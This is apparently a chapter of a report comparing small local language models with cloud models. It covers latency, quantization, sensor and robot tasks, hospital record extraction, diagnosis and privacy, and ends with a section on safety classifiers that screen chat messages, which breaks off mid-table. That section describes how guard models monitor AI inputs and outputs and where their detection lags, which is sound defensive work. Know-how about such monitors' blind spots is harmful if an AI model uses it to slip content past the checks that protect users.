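The two-point gap is between the best local and best cloud models in each setting, which nobody could have picked before seeing the results. Llama 3.1 8B was the best local model outdoors but trailed phi4-mini by almost 20 points indoors. Someone choosing one local model for both settings would have averaged 95.2% with phi4-mini, compared with 97.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indoors, phi4-mini made about 19 mistakes on 720 questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash made about 6. Those questions are about only 60 sets of readings, so the difference is uncertain.

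### What the program does for the model

The raw input includes the limits, but the model still has to compare each value with its range, pick out the readings that matter for the question and combine the results before it writes a single token. With this input, phi4-mini scored exactly 50.0% in all three rooms, most likely because it gave the same answer every time. The comparison sentences give the result of each comparison, and the status lines combine those results using the same rules that produced the correct answers. With the status lines, the model only has to work out which status the question is about and whether "yes" means safe or unsafe.

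The gap narrows because a program takes over work that large models do better than small ones, as the solver does in logic-grid puzzles. The cloud models gained nothing from the comparison sentences alone, presumably because they could already make most of those comparisons. phi4-mini's 97.4% is therefore evidence that it can interpret a question, but not that it can diagnose a room from measurements. A few lines of code would answer a fixed list of questions correctly every time, but the language model is useful because people ask in their own words.

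GPT-5.4 got a quarter of the indoor questions wrong, which is odd because the prompt nearly contained the answer. The expected answers may partly explain this. Some questions are reversed, for example asking whether any conditions are outside acceptable limits. For questions about both air and comfort, Varol and colleagues' rule makes the answer positive only when everything is acceptable. If their program applied that rule to a reversed question, it would have marked the right answer as wrong. Checking the reversed questions in their published dataset would show whether this happened.

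Once the prompt included comparisons, written reasoning lowered average accuracy in seven of eight cases. Formatting caused some of the loss. The models had to write their reasoning in XML, where a plain "<" sign can make the whole answer unreadable to a program, and about 13% of phi4-mini's answers were unreadable. But GPT-5.4 mini had no unreadable answers, and its indoor accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of input, still fell from 90.4% to 52.6%. Varol and colleagues found that models often correctly identified an exceeded limit and then gave the opposite answer. They suspect that a phrase like "not within limits" makes "no" more likely, even when the question is whether something is above the limit. Errors in the answer key for reversed questions could produce a similar pattern.

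These results are consistent with reasoning traces helping in deduction and mathematics, because this task needs very few steps once the program has run, and the prompt imposed a fixed three-step format.

### Why the order reverses

The time to an answer has two parts:

time = time to start + number of tokens × time per token

A direct answer is about one token long, so nearly all of its time is the wait for the first token. With raw indoor readings, phi4-mini took 0.21 seconds to answer directly. With reasoning, it wrote 141 tokens on average and took 3.56 seconds, so each additional token took about 24 milliseconds, a rate of 42 tokens a second.

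The cloud models took longer to start but generated tokens faster. If they also wrote about 150 tokens of reasoning, the extra 1.1 seconds works out to 7 or 8 milliseconds per token. On these figures, the laptop loses its lead after about 75 tokens, or two or three sentences. It loses its lead sooner against the GPT-5.4 models alone, because they gave direct answers in 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. The slower Gemini models raised the cloud average to 1.4 seconds.

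### The speed limit set by memory

To write a token, a model has to fetch from memory all the parameters it uses. If that is *b* bytes and the memory delivers *B* bytes per second, each token takes at least *b*/*B* seconds, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

For example, 4 billion parameters at 4 bits take up 2 GB. With a bandwidth of 1,000 GB a second, the processor can read them at most 500 times a second, which limits the model to 500 tokens a second. The table gives this limit for three dense models at the same bandwidth.

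| Model | Bytes per token | Most tokens per second | 200-token answer | 20,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B at 4 bits | 2 GB | 500 | 0.4 s | 40 s |
| 4B at 16 bits | 8 GB | 125 | 1.6 s | 160 s |
| 27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 74 | 2.7 s | 270 s |

Long traces are slower still, because the processor also reads the growing key-value cache. By the end of a 20,000-token trace, Llama 3 8B at 4 bits reads 2.6 GB of cache for each token on top of its 4 GB of parameters. The whole trace takes at least 106 seconds, compared with 80 without the cache reads.

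Real devices can run far slower than their memory bandwidth allows. In *Cloud to Edge*, Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) measured small computers that could go into a drone or a sensor station. The fastest, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, has a bandwidth of 102 GB a second, enough for a 4-bit 1.5B model to write about 136 tokens a second. The measured speed was 9 to 10 tokens a second, including the wait for the first token. A 0.5B model, a third of the size, reached only 13, so memory bandwidth cannot have been the main bottleneck. A Raspberry Pi 5 without an accelerator ran the 1.5B models at about 0.3 tokens a second, so a 200-token answer would take about 11 minutes.

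Processing a prompt is much faster than generating an answer, because the model can process many input tokens together and fetch the parameters once for all of them. In the sensor study, going from raw readings to comparisons and status lengthened the prompt from 326 to 437 tokens but added at most 0.03 seconds to local direct answers.

However, processing many tokens together takes a lot of arithmetic, which an ordinary processor does slowly. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a server with and without its graphics card. Without the card, the larger models needed 17 to 22 milliseconds per input token. At that rate, a 437-token prompt would take 7 to 10 seconds before the first word appeared, so the laptop's quick answers depended on its graphics card as much as on being local.

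### Network, queues and batching

A request to a cloud service first has to cross the network, and may then wait in a queue behind other users' requests. The service can use batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. If 32 people are using the same 4B model, one fetch of its 2 GB of weights can produce 32 tokens, one for each person. This raises the machine's total limit from 500 to 16,000 tokens a second, or somewhat less because each user has a separate cache, but each person still gets at most 500. Batching is one reason cloud services can charge so little per token, but a request may have to wait for its place in a batch.

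Requests can also queue on a local server, but Varol and colleagues tested a laptop with one user, and Khatib and colleagues sent requests one at a time. A hospital server that 50 people use at once would need batching too, and its response times would be closer to those of a cloud service.

Khatib and colleagues also estimated the effect of network delay by adding an assumed 30 or 60 milliseconds to every token from the remote server. A small computer on site then became more competitive for fast replies, while the server kept its advantage when accuracy mattered more. This method probably favours the local device, because a network mainly delays the first token. Later tokens can already be on their way while earlier ones arrive.

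### Tens of thousands of tokens per task

The small model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B writes 84,000 tokens for an average task on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis, and takes 10.2 minutes on OpenBMB's own service. That is about 137 tokens a second. Quantized to 4 bits, the model reads about 1.4 GB of parameters per token, so a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB a second would need at least 19 minutes for the same task, not counting the cache.

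Closed models can also be slow. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts GPT-6 Astra at 19.2 minutes per task at its highest effort setting, compared with a median of 12.6 minutes for models in the same price range. GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer. MiniCPM5 finishes sooner, but its index score is about a fifth as high. Among the open-weight models, Inkling 2 Mini takes 14.5 minutes and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes 29.4. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing token count by output speed, so they are estimates.

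The number of tokens a model writes depends on more than its size or the difficulty of the task. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Small models varied by a similar factor in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 19,000 for MiniCPM5-2B, 33,000 for Granite 4.2 8B and 56,000 for Ling 3.0 Tiny. Using a third of the tokens saves as much time as tripling the memory speed.

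On a local machine, a poor default setting can waste most of that time. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked the 27B model to write code for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default effort setting, "extra high", the model took 21 minutes and generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of drawing code. With reasoning switched off, it took 137 seconds. The slower drawing was clearly better, and the best Willison had got from any local model, but Willison didn't think it was worth the wait. When asked for just a circle, the model spent several minutes on an elaborate animation.

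Willison's times also fit the memory limit. Without reasoning, the 17 GB model wrote 27 tokens a second. If the computer read the whole file for each token, it was moving about 460 GB a second, which only an expensive machine can do. At that speed, no software adjustment would make generating 25,000 tokens quick. Willison recommends starting with low reasoning effort or none.

Cutting a trace short saves time only if the model has reached an answer by then. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested several models with a 512-token limit on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The 14B model Phi-4-Reasoning gave no usable answer on 96–98% of them. A lower effort setting is safer than a cut-off, provided the developer trained the model to use effort settings.

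### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantization from 16 to 4 bits reduces the bytes per token to a quarter, which quadruples the speed limit. It seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when answers are short. Khatib and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 on the 1,531 validation questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and its 4-bit and 5-bit versions scored about the same as the 16-bit one. Their 4-bit format uses about 4.8 bits per parameter on average because it stores some of the numbers more precisely.

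The sensor results support the same conclusion. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B could not have fitted on the laptop's graphics card. Varol and colleagues ran their models with the program Ollama. According to Renney and colleagues, Ollama uses 4 bits by default, so phi4-mini probably reached its 97.4% at 4 bits.

In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 11B Vision, which takes images and text, to answer questions about what a robot sees. This version was slightly more accurate than the same model on a cloud service.

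In all three studies, however, the answers were a letter, a word or at most 50 tokens, and rounding errors have many more chances to do harm in a reasoning trace. Suppose that rounding makes the model choose a harmful token once in 10,000. A one-word answer would almost never contain one, but a 20,000-token trace would contain at least one 86% of the time. A reasoning model can correct some of its mistakes, so accuracy would fall by less than that, but a test with one-letter answers cannot measure the drop. Anyone who plans to run a reasoning model at 4 bits should compare it with a more precise version on problems that need long traces.

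### When milliseconds matter

Ahmad and colleagues' robot was a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid that sent its camera images to a nearby server with a graphics card. The nearby server took 1,600 milliseconds on average to get from the camera image to the finished answer, compared with 1,685 for the cloud service. Writing the text took more than 85% of the time on the nearby server, so moving the model closer could save very little. A 2B model on the same server answered in less than half the time of the cloud service. It was less accurate, scoring 28% on a public test of robot vision compared with 41% for the 11B model, and it did worst on spatial relations and on moving among people.

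Saving 85 milliseconds hardly makes a robot safer when its system takes 1.6 seconds to answer. A robot walking at one metre per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, and less than 9 centimetres in the 85 milliseconds saved. Ahmad and colleagues argue that even tens of milliseconds can make a robot safer, for example when it avoids obstacles, and that is true of obstacle avoidance in general. But when a person steps into its path, a robot has to stop much sooner than 1.6 seconds later, so a simpler and faster controller has to handle stopping. The language model can help with slower decisions, such as which room to go to.

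Air quality in a room usually changes over minutes, so answering in 0.2 seconds rather than 1.4 makes no difference to safety. Better reasons for running the sensor model locally are that it works without a network connection and costs little. For 100,000 questions a day, Varol and colleagues estimate $0.064 of electricity for phi4-mini, not counting the price of the laptop, and $32 in fees for GPT-5.4 mini.

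Where time does matter for safety, the slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose a cloud service answers 99 requests out of 100 in one second and the last in 60 seconds. It averages 1.6 seconds, which is faster than a local model that always takes two. But if the answer has to arrive within five seconds, only the local model always meets that limit. If a task requires 50 requests, the chance of at least one 60-second wait rises to 39%.

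Engineers therefore often report p99, the time within which 99% of answers arrive. Varol and colleagues give only averages, and Khatib and colleagues did not measure p99. Cloud services have the more obvious worst case, since a lost connection means no answer. Local models can also stall, because the first request may have to wait while the model loads, a delay that Varol and colleagues excluded by sending a warm-up question. A small device can also overheat and slow down, and a reasoning model may get stuck in a loop.

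Capping the number of tokens limits how long a local model spends writing. At phi4-mini's speed, 200 tokens take at most about five seconds. Some requests will then end without an answer, so the system needs a rule for that case, such as treating the room as unsafe until someone has checked it. The alarm does not need to wait for the model. The program that writes the status line already detects when a sensor limit has been exceeded, so it can sound the alarm at once and leave the model to answer people's questions about it.

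## Patient records in hospitals: what on-site hosting protects

Medical records are confidential, so a hospital may prefer to run a model on its own server, even if a small one is less accurate. Small models can be good at finding a stated fact in a record, especially after training for that task, but they are clearly worse than large closed models at diagnosis.

On-site hosting keeps text inside the hospital's network and lets the model keep working when the internet connection fails. It also makes the hospital responsible for security, and it does not make the model's answers more accurate. Open weights let the hospital inspect the model and keep a fixed version of it, even on rented computers, though these benefits are often attributed to local hosting.

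### LLaMA 8B and GPT-4o mini on the same records

*Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the notes of 155 cardiology and 174 infectious-disease patients at a university hospital in Salvador, Brazil. For each patient, the models decided which of 14 conditions were present, such as diabetes, a past stroke or aspirin use. The four open-weight models ran in quantized form on a workstation with a 48 GB graphics card. The closed model, GPT-4o mini, received the notes over the internet after the hospital removed identifying details.

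The scores are balanced accuracies. Each is the average of the share of conditions present that the model found and the share of conditions absent that it left out. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

| | LLaMA 8B (local) | Qwen-32B (local) | GPT-4o mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, average | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Infectious diseases, average | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
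| Smoking | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Aspirin use | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Pain | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Seizures | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

LLaMA 8B trails the closed model by 10 points in cardiology and 6 in infectious diseases. In cardiology it found 96% of the conditions that were present, more than any other model, but its balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies that it also reported about 44% of the absent conditions as present. That may be acceptable for a list of patients that a nurse will check, but it would badly inflate a count of how many patients take aspirin.

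LLaMA 8B made some of its mistakes on easier notes. One note spelled out "systemic arterial hypertension" in Portuguese, and the model missed it even though the term was also in the prompt. Yet it correctly concluded that a patient had diabetes from a harder note, which stated that the patient denied having the disease but also recorded a diabetes drug and a high blood-sugar value.

Qwen-32B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini, so local hosting did not in itself reduce accuracy, although Qwen-32B took 24 minutes per cardiology patient. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, averaged only 0.78 in both departments, but its 671 billion parameters had to be compressed to less than 3 bits each to fit into the workstation's 240 GB of combined memory, which may have lowered its scores. GPT-4o mini is a cheaper closed model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how local models compare with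 today's flagship closed models.

Clinicians chose the conditions, but trained reviewers set the reference answers, using lists of typical Portuguese terms. When a model disagreed with the reference, the researchers checked the case and corrected the reference or improved the prompt. The corrections probably made the reference more accurate, but the researchers also partly tuned the prompts to the patients they tested the models on.

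### Finding a fact and drawing a conclusion

Extraction is easiest when the record states the fact outright. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Lausanne University Hospital using 500 French discharge letters. The researchers hid two sentences in half of the letters, one about a dinosaur called Jackson and one stating that Jackson is purple. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B, running on the hospital's own server, for the dinosaur's colour. It achieved an F1 score of 99.8%, which means it found nearly all the answers present and reported very few that were absent.

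The same model scored 21% at finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 letters, and the best of the six models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 35%. This task also looks like extraction, but a letter may mention an inflamed bowel without stating that the treatment caused it, so the reader has to make the connection. Small models of that generation failed at the task, but the study included no closed model, so it doesn't show whether a large one would have succeeded.

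*Using large language models to extract information from pediatric clinical reports* (Danhauser, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both open and closed models. On 100 invented German doctors' letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.3 out of 100 overall, GPT-4o mini 83.8 and GPT-4o 90.4. One task was to decide whether a child qualified for a study, which required an age between two and five and admission for an infection. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96% on age in years and 100% on infections, but only 81% when it had to combine the two. When a program combined the model's separate answers, the score rose to 97%, though GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 32B did slightly worse that way. Still, as with logic-grid puzzles, it can help to use the model only to read the text and let a program apply the rule.

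Accuracy seems to depend heavily on size below about 30 billion parameters. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports accuracies of 50.4%, 92.7% and 94.8% for the 7B, 32B and 70B versions of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model on questions about 183 patients' records. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size because DeepSeek built the 7B version on a base model for mathematics, which is not well suited to Finnish medical notes.

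Training an open-weight model for a single task can close its gap with a large closed model. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to classify brain haemorrhages in head-scan reports as acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. Gemma 3 12B is slightly above the limit for a small model. On 100 reports labelled by three radiologists, training raised its average F1 score from 0.667 to 0.845, compared with 0.850 for GPT-4o. The trained model needs only a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

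GPT-4o had also labelled the 2,000 real reports used for training. The small model reproduced GPT-4o's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and both scored below 0.5 on chronic haemorrhages. Training the hospital's local model therefore required sending de-identified reports to OpenAI once. Mansuri and colleagues tried to avoid using real reports by having GPT-4o invent some, but models trained on the invented reports did no better than the untrained one.

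The same approach also works outside medicine. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained a 0.5B model to identify relations between people, places and organisations in a text. It scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4, which had no training for the task. They attribute the lead to the training and do not claim that small models are better in general.

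### Diagnosis

A diagnosis usually depends on several findings and on knowing which diseases could explain them. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, tested models on 207 radiology cases published in 2025. Each model received the patient's history and a written description of the images, and had to pick one diagnosis from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses, counting the majority answer from three attempts.

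| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b (3.6B active) | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (3B active) | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5 |
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 91.8 |

On 1,000 such cases, Qwen3.5-9B would make about 130 more mistakes than GPT-5.1. The two sparse models come closer to GPT-5.1, which fits the earlier evidence that total parameters matter for recall even when few of them are active. All the open-weight models ran on hosted services, so the scores do not reflect any accuracy lost by compressing a model to fit a hospital's own hardware.

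Most wrong answers were plausible diagnoses from the list. Seven of Qwen3.5-9B's 49 errors were unrelated to the case or not on the list, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors. Claude Opus 4.6, rather than clinicians, classified the errors. When a doctor reviews the output, a plausible mistake is arguably more dangerous than an absurd one, which is easy to spot.

Training on 1,895 older cases raised gpt-oss-20b's score to 86.5% and Qwen3.5-35B's to 87.9%. Munim and colleagues found that the trained Qwen model was the only model to solve two cases of rare bone and tendon diseases, and that its training data contained similar cases. They conclude that training improved its familiarity with rare diseases more than its reasoning.

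Doctors rarely choose a diagnosis from a list of options. Xu and colleagues in Lausanne gave their six models the notes, test results and examinations of ten neurology patients and asked for possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. Three clinicians rated the answers, and no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion. Ten cases are too few to rank the models, but the ratings show that none was ready for use.

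*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for local models. Its system questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests whose results come from a real patient's record, then gives a diagnosis. On 551 cases covering seven conditions, the system was right 90.0% of the time with a local Qwen-3.5 model, 90.7% with GPT-5.2 in the cloud, and 85.3% with a local gpt-oss model, which counts as small by its active parameters.

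The set of seven conditions may explain much of the difference from Munim and colleagues' results. Radiology journals and case collections favour rare diseases, and a model needs less stored knowledge to recognise a common one such as pneumonia. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the system. In 4.4% of these, they accepted the system's diagnosis but not the one in the record, so some of the system's apparent errors were errors in the record.

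### Where the text goes and who keeps it

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* says privacy laws often require sensitive data to stay within secure environments, which makes cloud-only models harder to use. These laws can still allow a hospital to send notes to another company's computers. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital may let a company process patient data if a contract binds the company to act "only on documented instructions from the controller", meaning the hospital. Further rules apply if the data leave the EU. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) similarly allows a hospital to share data with a "business associate" that agrees in writing to protect them. On-site hosting makes such a contract unnecessary if no outside company has access to the data, but both laws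 still apply to the hospital.

A provider may keep a log of a request after answering it. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers whose contracts ruled out storage. A hospital that runs its own model decides what to log and when to delete it.

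### Outages, versions and inspection

In *Privacy-Preserving Local Language Models for Longitudinal Data Retrieval in Chronic Dermatologic Disease* (2026), researchers ran Qwen3 4B on a workstation with internet access disabled. The model answered 56 questions about each of 30 patients, and the researchers repeated this ten times, for a total of 16,800 requests. A cloud provider's outage would not have interrupted the work, but a failed graphics card would have, so a hospital that depends on the model needs a spare card.

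Open weights also let a hospital keep using a model after its developer withdraws it. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from its API on 14 July. A hospital that had tested the model on its own records would have had to repeat the tests with another one. For Mansuri and colleagues, a main argument for open-weight models is that a hospital can keep the exact version it has validated.

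A hospital that keeps a model's parameters can still get different answers if the prompt, the quantization or the software that runs the model changes. That software needs security updates, so the hospital has to repeat at least some of its tests after each one. A frozen model's information also goes out of date, so someone has to put new treatment guidelines and diagnosis codes in the prompt.

Anyone with a model's parameters can examine its inner workings, but so far this has been less useful to hospitals than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues compared signs that a diagnosis might be wrong, including the probability the model gave to the words of its answer and how consistently it reached the same diagnosis in five runs. Consistency ranked a correctly diagnosed case above an incorrectly diagnosed one 86% of the time, compared with 75% for probability. Hospitals can also check consistency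 with a closed model, because it requires no access to the model's inner workings.

With a high threshold for consistency, the system kept 49.4% of the cases and was right on 98.9% of those, so about 49 of its 52 errors were among the cases it would have passed to a doctor. A hospital could use such a filter to choose which cases its doctors review, after checking the threshold on its own patients. Like VibeThinker-3B's weighted vote, the filter cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

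### What the hospital has to do itself

University Hospital Bonn runs an open-weight model service for its more than 10,000 employees. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) did not consider local hosting secure by itself, because a model runs together with a chat interface, a serving program and many third-party software packages. A flaw, a wrong setting or malicious code in any of them could leak patient data.

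The locally hosted model is therefore also separated from the internet. Staff can reach the service only from the hospital's network, and the part of the server that holds the model has no route to the outside. Automated tests try to open forbidden connections and confirm that the attempts fail. If such a connection becomes possible, the software shuts down.

The hospital's own offices set further conditions:

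- The data protection officer required a written assessment and limited the storage of chats to 30 days.
- The information security officer required a live audit and documentation of the software and access controls.
- The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not collect statistics to monitor staff.
- The compliance department classified the hospital as a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act. Employees have to complete a course before they can log in.

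The chats and server logs contain patient data too, so they need the same protection as the records. Anyone who steals an unencrypted disk or an administrator's password can read them, wherever the model runs. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular testing, and Article 33 generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a way to record and examine activity on systems that hold patient data. A hospital with its own server has to keep people on staff who can do all this and deal with new security flaws as they appear.

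None of these measures checks whether an answer is true. In a one-week trial at Bonn, 22 radiologists used DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on ten kinds of task. Errors were critical if they could harm a patient when left uncorrected. The radiologists reported no critical errors when the model translated reports or simplified them for patients. Of the 16 who had it draft conclusions from findings, three reported critical errors, two of them more than once. These are only the errors that the radiologists noticed.

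When a provider learns of a fault from one customer, it can correct the model for every customer. A hospital with a fixed copy has to find the fault itself, decide whether to change the model, and test the new version. If it chose a small model to keep records private, it may also have accepted more errors, and a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient more than a well-controlled transfer of data would.

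### Private cloud contracts

The main alternative to on-site hosting is to run the model in a closed-off part of a cloud provider's system, under a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. Hospitals already do this. *MedError*, a study of mistakes in extracting medical concepts, used GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models in a version of Microsoft's Azure cloud approved for patient data, and ran Llama models locally for comparison. The Brazilian hospital used GPT-4o mini through a company whose platform the national health regulator had cleared.

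Cloud and on-site hosting can be hard to tell apart. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* describes "offline deployments" of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 within the infrastructure of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, with no patient data leaving the hospital. Because GPT-5 is a closed model, its deployment may well have been in a private cloud environment that the hospital controls. A hospital considering such an offer should ask where the computers are and who can log in to them.

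There is a good case for these contracts. They give a hospital access to the models that did best at diagnosis, without the eight large graphics cards that Bonn needed. Lausanne's server had three older cards with 24 GB each, and the team had to move parts of some models to slower memory. A large cloud provider also has more security staff than most hospitals and can switch to another data centre if one fails. If a hospital already keeps its records with such a provider, running a model there doesn't expose the records to another company.

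The hospital still has to trust the provider to keep to the contract, and can only partly verify that it does. It can reduce the risk by removing names and other identifiers before it sends a text, but a small general-purpose model may not be the right tool. In Lausanne, the best such model scored 0.34 at finding identifiers, and Llama 3.1 8B found no names. An older kind of language model that the Lausanne hospital had trained on its own documents scored 0.94. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a study in which Llama 3 8B exceeded 98% with a tool designed for the purpose. The set-up therefore probably matters more than the model, though some identifiers will get through even at 98%.

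A hospital can also rent computers in a private cloud and install an open-weight model on them. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Open-weight model on site | Open-weight model in a private cloud | Closed model in a private cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text leaves the hospital's network | no | yes | yes |
| Who could keep logs | hospital | hospital and, within the contract, provider | hospital and, within the contract, provider |
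| Works without an internet connection | yes | no | no |
| How long a version lasts | as long as the hospital wants | as long as the hospital wants | until the provider retires it |
| Hospital can inspect the parameters | yes | yes | no |
| Who maintains the system | hospital | both | mostly provider |

A hospital can use local and remote models for different tasks. It can train a small local model to fill a registry from scan reports, and staff can check a sample of the entries against the originals. It can also use a stronger remote model, under contract, to suggest diagnoses that a doctor will review. If the connection fails, the registry work can continue, but doctors have to manage without the suggestions.

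## Safety classifiers that check every message

A hospital or company that offers a chat model often adds a second model, called a safety classifier or guard model, to detect harmful content such as instructions for a crime or encouragement of self-harm. The classifier checks each message before the chat model processes it and each answer before the user sees it. Ten questions and their ten answers require twenty checks, so even a small cost or delay per check adds up.

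Guard models with 8 billion parameters or fewer are faster than much larger models and recognise plainly harmful messages about as well. They do much worse when a policy has exceptions and conditions, because they then have to work out which rule applies.

### The cost of checking everything

In January 2025, Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous weapons information added 23.7% to the computation of the model they protected, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation in some of the company's launches.

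Users usually see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a check at the end may come too late. An ordinary classifier could check after every 32 tokens, but unless the system stores earlier results, it would have to reread the answer from the start each time. For a 1,024-token answer, it would read 16,896 tokens over 32 checks, more than 16 times the length of the answer.

Guards that write out their reasoning take even longer. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds per check for an 8B guard of this kind and 57 milliseconds for its own 8B guard, which reasons in its internal states instead.

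### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 0.6B, 4B and 8B versions. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team trained it on 1.19 million examples to label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" covers cases on which reasonable policies differ, and an operator can treat these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team tested the models on seven English sets of prompts and reported F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags:

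F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published averages use whichever mode did better on each test. The table also gives the averages for a single mode throughout.

| Model | Better mode on each test | Always strict | Always loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

In a single mode, the 8B model scores slightly below an older guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which scores 87.0. Switching modes between test sets is fair because some sets follow stricter policies than others. But an operator would have to try both modes on its own messages to find out which one fits.

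The 8B model scores only about two points higher here than the 0.6B model, despite having 13 times as many parameters. The gap is wider on prompts in 30 less common languages, where the 0.6B model averages 72.2 in strict mode and the 8B model 83.9. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a similarly small effect of size on general safety tests for a later family of guards, with the 0.6B version second only to the 8B version at classifying prompts.

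A separate streaming version of Qwen3Guard judges an answer token by token. It stores its intermediate results, so it processes each token only once. It flags the answer when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Its F1 scores on English answers are about two to three points lower than those of the ordinary version because it has to judge before the sentence is complete.

To measure the delay, the Qwen team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. In 86% of them, the streaming version first flagged a problem within that sentence. In reasoning traces, it detected the harmful content within 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases. A service can hold back the latest few dozen tokens so that users don't see text the guard hasn't checked. The report gives only relative processing times, not how many seconds a check takes.

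### gpt-oss-safeguard

A conventional classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy along with each message and reasons about whether the message breaks it before giving a verdict. The operator of a gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and change it the next day without retraining the model.

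gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sparse versions, a 20B with 3.6 billion active parameters and a 120B with 5.1 billion. The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with GPT-5 on three tests. In the first, the model applies several policies to the same text, and its answer counts only if it is right about all of them. The other two columns in the table show F1 scores on public sets of messages.

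| Model | All policies right | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 20B model matches GPT-5. It is the same size as the original gpt-oss-20b, so most of its lead over that model must come from training. The low scores in the first column are partly due to the all-or-nothing scoring.

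OpenAI published no false-alarm rates or response times for these models. It acknowledges that they can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

### An independent comparison

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested both designs alongside general-purpose models on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and on a similar set of answers. The table shows some of the results, with times measured one prompt at a time.

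| Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 95.8% |
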